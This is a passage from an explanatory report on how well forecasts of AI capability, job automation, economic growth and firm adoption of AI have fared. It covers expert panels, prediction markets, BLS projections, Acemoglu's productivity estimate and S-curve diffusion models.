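Its first results, in 2025, showed how much disagreement a median can hide. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. The most optimistic quarter put the chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%.

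A reporting mistake also shows how much the wording of a question matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. An expert who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks that 70% of the panel will recognise it if it comes and nobody will otherwise, should answer 21%.

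The panel's forecasts of capability for 2026 were too low. In August 2025 Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected less. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for both experts and superforecasters, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July.

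Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also read the scores on the wrong scale. Progress tends to multiply a low score, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

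Forecasters did better when they were predicting over a shorter period and had a trend to follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of security tasks, forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026, and they were right.

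*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, reports forecasts of when an AI system will first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022 but now expected faster progress. Both groups predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reach the same success rate on tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, and Todd notes that it had reached three hours by April.

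The panel remains cautious about the longer term. The median panellist thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The two groups also differ about the feedback loop in AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon speed up progress so much that two years matched the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. Planners who watch the task horizon can use this conditional estimate because it links a distant event to something they can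 measure much earlier.

### Prediction markets and Metaculus

A prediction market replaces the panel with traders. In the simplest kind, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "no" share does the reverse. A "yes" price of 30 cents implies about a 30% chance that the event will happen. Anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, which pushes the price towards a more accurate forecast.

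Traders have less incentive to correct a market's price when the question closes further in the future. Suppose a trader gives low-cost robot picking an even chance by 2034, and "yes" shares cost 45 cents. She expects to get back 50 cents in eight years, but a savings account that pays 4% would turn her 45 cents into 62, so she doesn't buy. If the price were 60 cents, a "no" share would cost 40 cents and she would still expect 50 back, while the savings account would give her 55. She has no reason to trade at any price between about 37 and 63 cents. For a question that closes in one year, that range is only 48 to 52 cents. Paying interest on traders' stakes would narrow the range, but without it the price on a distant question can be far from what informed people believe.

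Sempere points out another way that markets can be distorted in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If the question is whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, traders who correctly bet yes win money when it matters least, so they have more incentive to bet no. Markets also cannot settle bets on human extinction.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of interest because its users compete for points instead of money. Its main forecast weights each user by past accuracy. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, including 56 about AI, that compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. For an event that has not occurred in *n* years, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions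 and 0.88 on those about AI. The margin may be smaller for AI because those questions were harder. Most questions on the site run for only a month to a year.

A website that scores people's forecasts must define exactly what counts as "yes", and that narrows the question. Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. Both require a system to pass as human in conversation. The easier one also requires it to pass the American college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one adds answering questions on any subject at an expert level, passing programming interviews and assembling a physical kit. A forecast on such a question gives the date when AI will meet the last condition, which may be long after AI has transformed office work.

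Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on these questions has fallen from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, which would put even the harder question in about 2030. By late July 2026, Metaculus showed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The harder date had therefore moved about two years later while AI was beating most forecasts. Metaculus does not publish a reason. Forecasters may have revised their view of the robotics, which would matter more to the retailer than any mathematics score.

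The percentage of work that has been automated can also be hard to define. Sempere gives the example of a restaurant that designs a new menu around what machines can cook instead of automating its existing kitchen. Nobody can say what percentage of the old work a machine now does. The retailer's robot warehouse would raise the same difficulty, since it would store the goods differently and the retailer might stop selling whatever the arms cannot grip.

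### AI systems as forecasters

AI may also be able to forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future*, an October 2025 update from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a disagreement over how soon AI will match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The institute's ForecastBench asks people and AI systems the same questions and scores both as the outcomes become known.

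Wilson and Bash (2025) reported in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus clearly outperformed a team of the ten best bots. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bots had not improved significantly that quarter. In 2026, however, the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. One of them, built by the company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, runs several models and has another model combine their reasoning.

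The improvement comes from better models and from better use of them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, estimates that new models add about 0.9 points a month and that good supporting software adds about as much as nine months of that gain. In an autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winning bots combined several forecasts for each question.

Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, disputes how much this means. Its article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the institute's summary of a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters left out qualifications in the full report. Another, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that one of the two types of question concerns data series such as interest rates and stock prices. Statistical methods can do well on those without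 any understanding of events. A reader commenting on the October update objected instead that it was unfair to the AI to compare its single forecast with the median of many superforecasters.

For a planner, the more important limit is time. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but nobody can score a ten-year question from 2026 until 2036. Researchers cannot easily test a language model on past events either, because its training data already covers the outcomes. AI forecasters do make it cheaper to ask hundreds of short-range questions about robot prices and orders, and a firm can find out within a year how well calibrated a forecaster is on that subject.

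### From months to ten years

All these forecasters have their best records on questions that close within a year or so. One argument that their skill carries over to longer forecasts is that their methods don't depend on the date. They look up how often similar things have happened, break a question into parts and change their minds when the evidence changes. Tetlock's nuclear specialists kept their advantage over 25 years. In four years, the superforecasters went from forecasting the slowest AI progress of any group to forecasting faster progress than the experts, which suggests that they do learn, and a planner can ask them again every year. Most forecasters have also been right so far to expect no large effects on the economy.

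Sempere argues that people who practise on short questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that this rule can fail over ten years. The failure is hard to notice because it barely affects their scores. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. After 49 quiet years, the second has the better Brier score. If the disaster happens in the fiftieth year, their total penalties are still almost equal, at 0.98 for the first and 1.00 for the second. Sempere also quotes Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, in which Tetlock accepts that nobody has shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead.

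The AI record since 2021 supports Sempere on capability. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters were skilled, but they expected too little change and were wrong within one to three years. Forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment have done well so far. A planner therefore has more reason to trust a panel's caution about economic effects than its caution about what software will be able to do, although a few years of evidence cannot show how long the economic forecasts will stay accurate.

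The retailer's robot, which belongs to neither group, is most like the physical tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, and researchers' forecasts for those were too early. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. In 2022 they expected it in 2027, so the forecast had slipped by five and a half years in the six years between surveys. When an engineer tells the retailer that reliable picking is five years away, the retailer should ask what she would have predicted five years ago.

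## How are forecasts of job automation made, and how have they fared?

Economists usually forecast the effect of automation on jobs by scoring each occupation on how much of its work machines could do, then counting the people employed in occupations with high scores. They seldom ask anyone for a date, which avoids the round numbers people give when a survey asks for a year, but the scores still rest on somebody's opinion of what machines can do.

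### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne used this approach in *The Future of Employment* (2013) to estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They took their job descriptions from O\*NET, an American government database of the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation requires.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about.

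To extend the labels to other occupations, they identified three kinds of work that engineers would find hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects, creative thinking, and dealing with people. They then chose nine O\*NET ratings that measure how much of this work an occupation demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. The robot our retailer wants would need dexterity around the middle of this scale.

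A statistical program then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the labels depended on the nine ratings. It gave every occupation a hidden score *f*, which was similar for occupations with similar ratings, and turned the score into a probability:

probability of computerisation = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne applied the program to 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of American jobs in 2010. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk and made up 47% of the jobs. Those below 30% counted as low risk and made up 33%.

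They trained the program on half of the hand labels and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It reached an AUC of almost 0.9, where guessing scores 0.5. This shows that the labels were consistent with the O\*NET ratings, but not that they were right, because the labels were the researchers' own opinions.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs in their 47% figure could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations, and they looked only at whether machines could replace people in jobs that existed in 2010. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with most transport, logistics and office workers being replaced in a first wave. Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

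### Nine per cent or 47

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They scored jobs by the tasks that individual workers reported, and found that on average 9% of jobs in 21 mostly rich countries could be automated, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The figure for the United States was also 9%, according to OnLabor's *New OECD Study Finds Lower Job Threat from Robots*.

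Forecasts can reach very different totals for the same work depending on whether they score whole occupations or individual jobs. Suppose a job counts as at risk if machines could do at least 70% of it, and an occupation has 100 bookkeepers. Twenty of them only enter data, and machines could do 95% of their work. The other eighty also advise clients, and machines could do 65% of theirs. The average is 71%, so scoring the occupation puts all 100 jobs at risk, while scoring each job puts 20 at risk. If machines could do only 60% of the eighty's work, the average would fall to 67%, and scoring the occupation would put no jobs at risk, while scoring each job would still put 20 at risk.

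So averaging can push the total up or down. Arntz and colleagues think it mostly raised the total, because occupations labelled high-risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. GeekWire reported that a later OECD working paper raised the estimate to about 14% of jobs in 32 countries. None of these estimates has a date, and none includes the jobs that automation might create.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

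The two decades that Frey and Osborne gave as their longer period have not yet passed, but the first wave of automation has so far not come on the scale they described. Their data covered about 143 million American jobs in 2010. By 2025 there were 170.3 million, according to *Employment Projections* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and nearly 19 million of those were still in office and administrative support. Transport and warehousing employed 6.7 million people in 2024, 39% more than the BLS had projected ten years earlier, and manufacturing employment also grew over that decade, according to the agency's *Industry Projections Evaluation*.

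These are broad groups, and some occupations inside them shrank. In a 2022 article for BLS, the sociologist Michael Handel looked at individual occupations that writers on automation had named as examples. He found little sign that job losses had sped up since the recent advances in AI. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a newsletter summary, reports that employment rose in many of these occupations. But Handel's figures for actual employment stop in 2018, before today's language models, and he took his occupations from the whole literature, so he was not testing Frey and Osborne's ranking.

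Handel also explains why a job that machines could do may survive. Only 1.7 million of the three million drivers that some writers counted as threatened by self-driving trucks drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove vehicles such as cement mixers rather than long motorway routes. Firms often give workers new tasks when machines take over old ones. Growing orders can also make up for lost jobs, as Amazon's Tye Brady argued, but Handel warns that this stops working if demand levels off while automation continues.

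Frey and Osborne's judgments about what could be automated have held up unevenly. They thought robots were unlikely to fully match human perception and handling within a decade or two, which still looks reasonable. They expected software to take over much of programmers' work, which looks more accurate now than it did for years. They also thought highly creative occupations were safe for decades, but BLS now says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts, design and media.

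### What an exposure score measures

After ChatGPT, researchers stopped asking whether machines could do a whole job and asked how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a model could at least halve the time each task takes. Some tasks needed only the model, and others needed extra software built around it. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the researchers calculated exposure in three ways, which amount to

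exposure = (*D* + *w* × *S*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of tasks in the occupation, *D* is the number that a model could speed up directly, and *S* is the number that it could speed up only with additional software. The weight *w* is 0, ½ or 1. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 4 are direct and 8 need software, is 20%, 40% or 60% exposed, depending on the weight given to the tasks that need software, which may not exist yet.

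Those ratings describe the AI of 2023. Newer measures use records of how people use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, match work-related uses of Claude to O\*NET tasks and give more weight to uses where the AI does the task itself than to those where it assists. Microsoft researchers match conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to broader work activities and account for how often the AI succeeded. Neither company can see whether the user works in the occupation being measured, so a warehouse manager who asks Claude about a contract could raise the measured exposure of lawyers.

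In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five measures of occupations' exposure to AI, three based on judgments of what AI could do and two on observed use. It ranked every occupation on each measure, took the median rank within each of the two groups, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure. BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or adoption. "Very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others.

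Exposure alone does not determine employment. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40% of an occupation's work, which gives the occupation an exposure score of 40%. A firm then needs 20% less labour for each order. If orders stay the same, it needs 20% fewer people. If faster or cheaper service brings 25% more orders, it needs as many people as before, and if orders grow by more than that, it has to hire.

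BLS adds that all five measures treat tasks as independent. In practice, one task that only a person may do can delay automation of the rest, as with the radiologists whose insurers still require a doctor's reading. The judgment-based scores also assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, which is a poor guide to the systems a firm will be able to buy in 2033.

### The official ten-year projections

BLS also publishes ten-year employment projections, covering about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. It starts with the number of people who will be available for work, then projects the whole economy and each industry's output, employment and mix of occupations. The 2025–35 edition projects job growth of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade.

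That total cannot show whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because BLS assumes full employment in the final year. A larger labour force therefore automatically means more jobs. BLS also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. If AI raised productivity faster but equally in every industry, output would be higher and the projected number of jobs would stay the same. An uneven effect would change the figures, but BLS has no data to estimate it. The agency says its projections describe what would happen under these assumptions, and that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before.

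BLS therefore accounts for AI one occupation at a time. Staff read exposure studies and interview experts, then change the expected mix of jobs where they find convincing evidence. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the approach through case studies. Although AI can speed up document review for both lawyers and paralegals, BLS projected that by 2033 employment would grow by 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals. The latest edition projects that by 2035 office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, while the number of data scientists will grow by 34.6%. It projects growth of 3.1% in transport and warehousing, the sector that matters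 to the retailer.

In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that it correctly predicted whether employment would grow or decline in 86% of the 22 major occupational groups. But 18 of those groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time. BLS had projected average growth of 6.5%, and the actual figure was 12.9%, partly because of the expansion that followed the pandemic.

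A better test compares the forecasts of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with a naive rule that every occupation keeps its 2014 share of all jobs. BLS's total error in those shares was 7% smaller than the rule's for detailed occupations and about a sixth smaller for the 22 major groups. BLS did clearly better than the rule on production and office work, where automation has been changing employment for decades and there was a trend to extend, but worse on management and healthcare support. Among industries, it expected utilities, information, manufacturing and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four gained them. For 2008–18, BLS correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time.

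This record supports using the projections for direction and rough size, as BLS itself advises. It gives little evidence of how they would do if AI broke with past trends, because no such break has occurred in the periods BLS has evaluated. Frey and Osborne instead tried to look past historical trends, but had no data to check their result against.

### Acemoglu's estimate as multiplication

To get from tasks to the whole economy, Daron Acemoglu multiplied a few numbers together. He used a result called Hulten's theorem: when one activity becomes cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, from the work of Eloundou and colleagues, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years:

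0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of all tasks

In those tasks AI would save 27% of the cost of labour. But tasks also use machines, buildings and materials, so the saving on total cost is smaller. If labour makes up about 57% of the cost, the result is

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

which matches Acemoglu's published estimate of at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The figure is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He then cut it to below 0.53%, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy to learn.

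This multiplication has no term for progress in AI after the date of the inputs. The forecaster has to decide how far each number will rise, and because the numbers multiply, modest changes compound quickly. The first row of the table below is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations that use the same labour share.

| | Tasks exposed | Worth automating within ten years | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
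|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Cheaper AI | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Cheaper and more capable AI | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.6% |
| AI that can do most tasks | 60% | 80% | 60% | 16% |

Other economists have changed the inputs in similar ways. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, kept the 23% but counted more work as exposed and assumed that savings would rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. It estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

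Acemoglu's formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) start with a similar multiplication, in which AI makes knowledge workers 30% more productive and they do 60% of the work, so output rises by 18%. They then add a percentage point to annual growth because they expect more productive researchers and engineers to innovate faster. Over 20 years, the 18% gain and annual growth of 2.5% together nearly double output per worker. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's forecast comes from assumptions that his formula has no term for.

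### From 0.07 to 30 points of growth

Cunningham collected 14 such forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025. The table below shows half of them. They include work by the OECD, the bank Goldman Sachs, and the economists Korinek and Suh, along with Epoch AI's GATE model.

| Forecast | Added growth, percentage points a year | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
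| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | AI affects about 10% of GDP, with rising savings |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | AI saves 30% on the tasks it does, and slow-growing sectors hold the economy back |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 | Acemoglu's formula with other inputs, or a repeat of the computing or electricity boom |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Firms adopt AI widely, and it could replace up to a quarter of current work |
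| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | Huge investment in computing leads to automation of most tasks |

The column mixes estimates of productivity and GDP, and its last two figures appear to be total growth rates, not additions to growth. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not himself expect 30% average growth over the next ten years.

Even so, the gap is too wide for definitions to explain. The first five forecasters assume that AI will do a limited part of the work, and disagree about how large a part. The last two assume that machines will eventually do nearly all of it, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits output. The seven figures average about 7 points, a rate none of these forecasters expects, so a planner is better off choosing between the two assumptions than using the average.

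The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed for their 2026 study gave forecasts close to the OECD's. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, they expected about as much additional growth as Goldman Sachs did, which is far from Korinek and Suh's figure.

### Early job losses, and the question of young workers

Some occupations exposed to AI have begun to shrink. Employment in the 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed, which have about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%. The 18 occupations together lost only about 20,000 jobs, so others in the group must have gained over 100,000. Medical secretaries were among those that grew fast, which again suggests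 that demand can outweigh exposure.

The figures include workers of all ages, but the sharpest dispute is about the youngest. There is good reason to look for an effect among them first. Handel notes that firms often shed jobs by not replacing people who leave. The people who lose out are then those who would otherwise have been hired, many of them straight from school or university. Beginners may also do more of the routine tasks that AI handles best, such as summarising documents or answering simple queries.

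The Daily Herald cites an analysis by Goldman Sachs economists that fits this account. Job openings in the occupations where AI is most likely to replace people have fallen below their pre-pandemic level. But openings also fell, more gradually, in occupations that are less exposed or where AI mostly assists, so something other than AI was holding back hiring across the economy. A general slowdown hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. Older causes also persist. Customers were serving themselves online, and companies were moving call centres abroad, long before ChatGPT.

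To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare younger and older workers in the same occupation and, if possible, the same firm, before and after the tools became useful. If AI is replacing beginners, hiring of young people should have fallen mainly in exposed occupations, while their older colleagues kept their jobs. If the cause is a general slowdown, hiring of young people should have fallen in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. If the decline began before the tools were useful, AI cannot have started it. Researchers can make this comparison with payroll records, but not with the BLS survey behind the 18-occupation figure, which does not record age.

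The answer matters to a government planning training for 2033. If AI is removing entry-level jobs, fewer people will gain the experience that senior jobs require, and a shortage of senior workers will appear years later. If the slowdown is temporary and the government cuts training places because of it, it will make the mistake hospitals would have made by following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

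## How fast do firms take up new technology, and can that be forecast?

To estimate AI's effect on output, Acemoglu had to assume how much of the work exposed to AI would be automated by firms within ten years. Since the 1950s, economists and marketing researchers have forecast this kind of take-up by studying how earlier technologies spread. *Adoption* means that one firm takes up a technology, and *diffusion* means that the technology spreads across firms over time. A diffusion forecast counts the firms that already have the technology and extends that count along a curve, so it needs no theory of what the technology can do.

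### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Zvi Griliches brought S-curves into the study of technology in 1957, as Wagenvoort (2026) recounts in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford. Griliches was studying hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant widely in the 1930s. In each area, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. He described this with the logistic curve:

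*Y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *Y* is the share at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes 4.4/*k* years. Farmers in Iowa took about four years, so their *k* was about 1.1.

Griliches then explained why the curves differed between areas. Adoption was faster and reached a higher ceiling where hybrids added more to farmers' profits. The starting date depended mostly on the seed companies, which had to breed hybrids for each climate and began with the largest markets. Farmers in Alabama started years after those in Iowa partly because nobody was selling seed that suited their land. A small retailer may likewise get warehouse robots late because suppliers design them for Amazon first.

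Zvi Griliches had to choose a ceiling for each state, the share of corn acreage that hybrids would eventually reach, while farmers in some states were still switching. He set several southern ceilings well below 100%. When the economist Robert Dixon revisited the question in 1980, with two more decades of data, farmers in nearly every state were planting almost nothing but hybrids. The ceilings had risen because the seeds kept improving.

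### The Bass model

The logistic curve describes the shape of diffusion without explaining it. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing professor, proposed that some buyers adopt a product on their own and others because earlier buyers did. If *F* is the share of all eventual adopters who already have the product, the chance that one of the others adopts it this year is

*p* + *q* × *F*

where *p* measures independent adoption and *q* measures imitation. If *p* is zero, the result is a logistic curve.

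Suppose 1,000 warehouses will eventually use picking robots, with *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38. These values are about average for the consumer products that marketing researchers have studied. In the first year, 30 warehouses install the robots. In the second year 40 do, of which 29 would have done so anyway and 11 are following the first 30. Installations peak at about 110 in the eighth year, when imitation accounts for 95 of them, and then fall because fewer warehouses are left without robots.

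A good fit to an S-curve does not prove that firms imitate each other. If robots get cheaper every year and warehouses pay different wages, each warehouse may install robots once they are worthwhile for it, regardless of what its rivals do, and total adoption can follow an S-curve. Distinguishing the two explanations requires other evidence, such as experiments in which researchers tell some firms what their rivals are doing.

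### Two ceilings for the same data

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share of all employers using AI as 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. What will that share be in mid-2031?

The logistic formula can be rearranged as

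ln(*Y* / (*L* − *Y*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

The left side of the equation rises in a straight line over time, so once a forecaster has chosen a ceiling, two readings determine the whole curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the left side rises from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so *k* is 0.50. With a ceiling of 40%, it rises from −0.27 to 0.47 in the same period, so *k* is 0.84.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
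|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| May 2026 | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| October 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| October 2027 | 35% | 31% |
| October 2028 | 47% | 36% |
| Mid-2031 | 78% | 40% |

In May 2026 the two curves are about a quarter of a percentage point apart. The survey figure can move by more than that in two weeks (it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February), so the data cannot show which curve is right. The actual figure for early May was 19.5%, below both. The forecast also depends on when the forecaster makes it. With July's reading of 21.5% instead of October's, the same method gives 68% and 39% for mid-2031.

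Neither ceiling is absurd. Many small businesses may never need AI, which supports the lower one. But Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that average use among firms with 250 or more employees had reached 40.7% by October 2026. A national ceiling of 40% would mean that the rate for all firms never exceeds the current rate for the largest ones.

People have already mistaken a pause in this series for a slowdown. Willison recalls a chart that the investment company Apollo published in September 2025, in which AI use at large firms appeared to fall from a peak of about 14% in July to about 12%. A year later, after the bureau had broadened its question, the figure for large firms was 40% and rising.

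A year earlier, a forecaster could just as easily have made the opposite mistake. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the older data and found that growth in adoption rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Extending the first line from its start of 3.7% in September 2023 would have given a forecast of about 6% for late 2025, but the actual figure was about 10%. Poleg estimated the date of the break from the data and calls the result exploratory.

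### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Wagenvoort shows that letting a computer choose the best-fitting ceiling introduces its own bias. He simulated 10,000 S-curves with a known ceiling, added random noise and fitted a curve to only the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one. The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

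The cause is that early data fit a low ceiling and a high one almost equally well, which also kept METR from fitting an S-curve to its task horizons. The data do determine the growth rate, which Wagenvoort's fits estimated with little bias. His forecasts stayed close to the truth until about 20% of the ceiling and then were too low. He thinks this may partly explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

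The most common fitting method, non-linear least squares, did better on average but much worse in individual cases. Its median estimate of the ceiling was 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

Wagenvoort also developed a correction. It simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far too low their fitted ceilings come out, and scales up the estimate from the actual data to match. In simulations, the median corrected estimate was about right. The correction works less well on noisy data, and it assumes that the technology follows the curve. For electric cars, it gives a share of about 70% of new sales by 2030, but Wagenvoort had only 15 yearly figures and presents this as an illustration of the method.

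Because of this bias, a fitted ceiling of 40% for AI adoption could mean that the true ceiling is 40% or that it is much higher. If the true ceiling is 40%, adoption in the Census figures is already more than 60% of the way there, and the fit might be fairly reliable. If it is 100%, adoption is a quarter of the way there, and the fit would probably be too low.

### The hindcasts of 120 technologies

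Unlike simulated curves, real technologies may not follow the formula exactly. Wagenvoort and colleagues collected 1,362 data series and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They knew roughly where each one had levelled off, so they could make forecasts from its earlier data and compare them with what happened.

They used a more flexible curve than the logistic, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

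*Y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*βk*(*t* − *t*₀)))^(1/*β*)

When *β* is 1, this is the logistic curve. They set *β* to 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth peak at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50% and slow more gradually afterwards. They began with a range of plausible ceilings and growth rates, gave more weight to those that fitted the data, and turned the whole range into a probabilistic forecast rather than relying on a single best-fitting ceiling.

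Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, even when made decades ahead from a starting point of 5% of the ceiling. That is good for long-range forecasting, but a factor of two either side of 40% is a range of 20% to 80%, which includes both curves for AI in 2031.

The Bass model performed poorly in the same tests. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve that grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, gave strongly biased forecasts. Farmer had said in an earlier talk that the Gompertz curve explained most of the pattern in 47 technologies. The later study attributed this mistake to averaging technologies that grow at different speeds, which can produce something like a Gompertz curve even if each technology follows another shape. The national figure for AI use is also an average, covering large and small firms in industries that are adopting AI at very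 different speeds.

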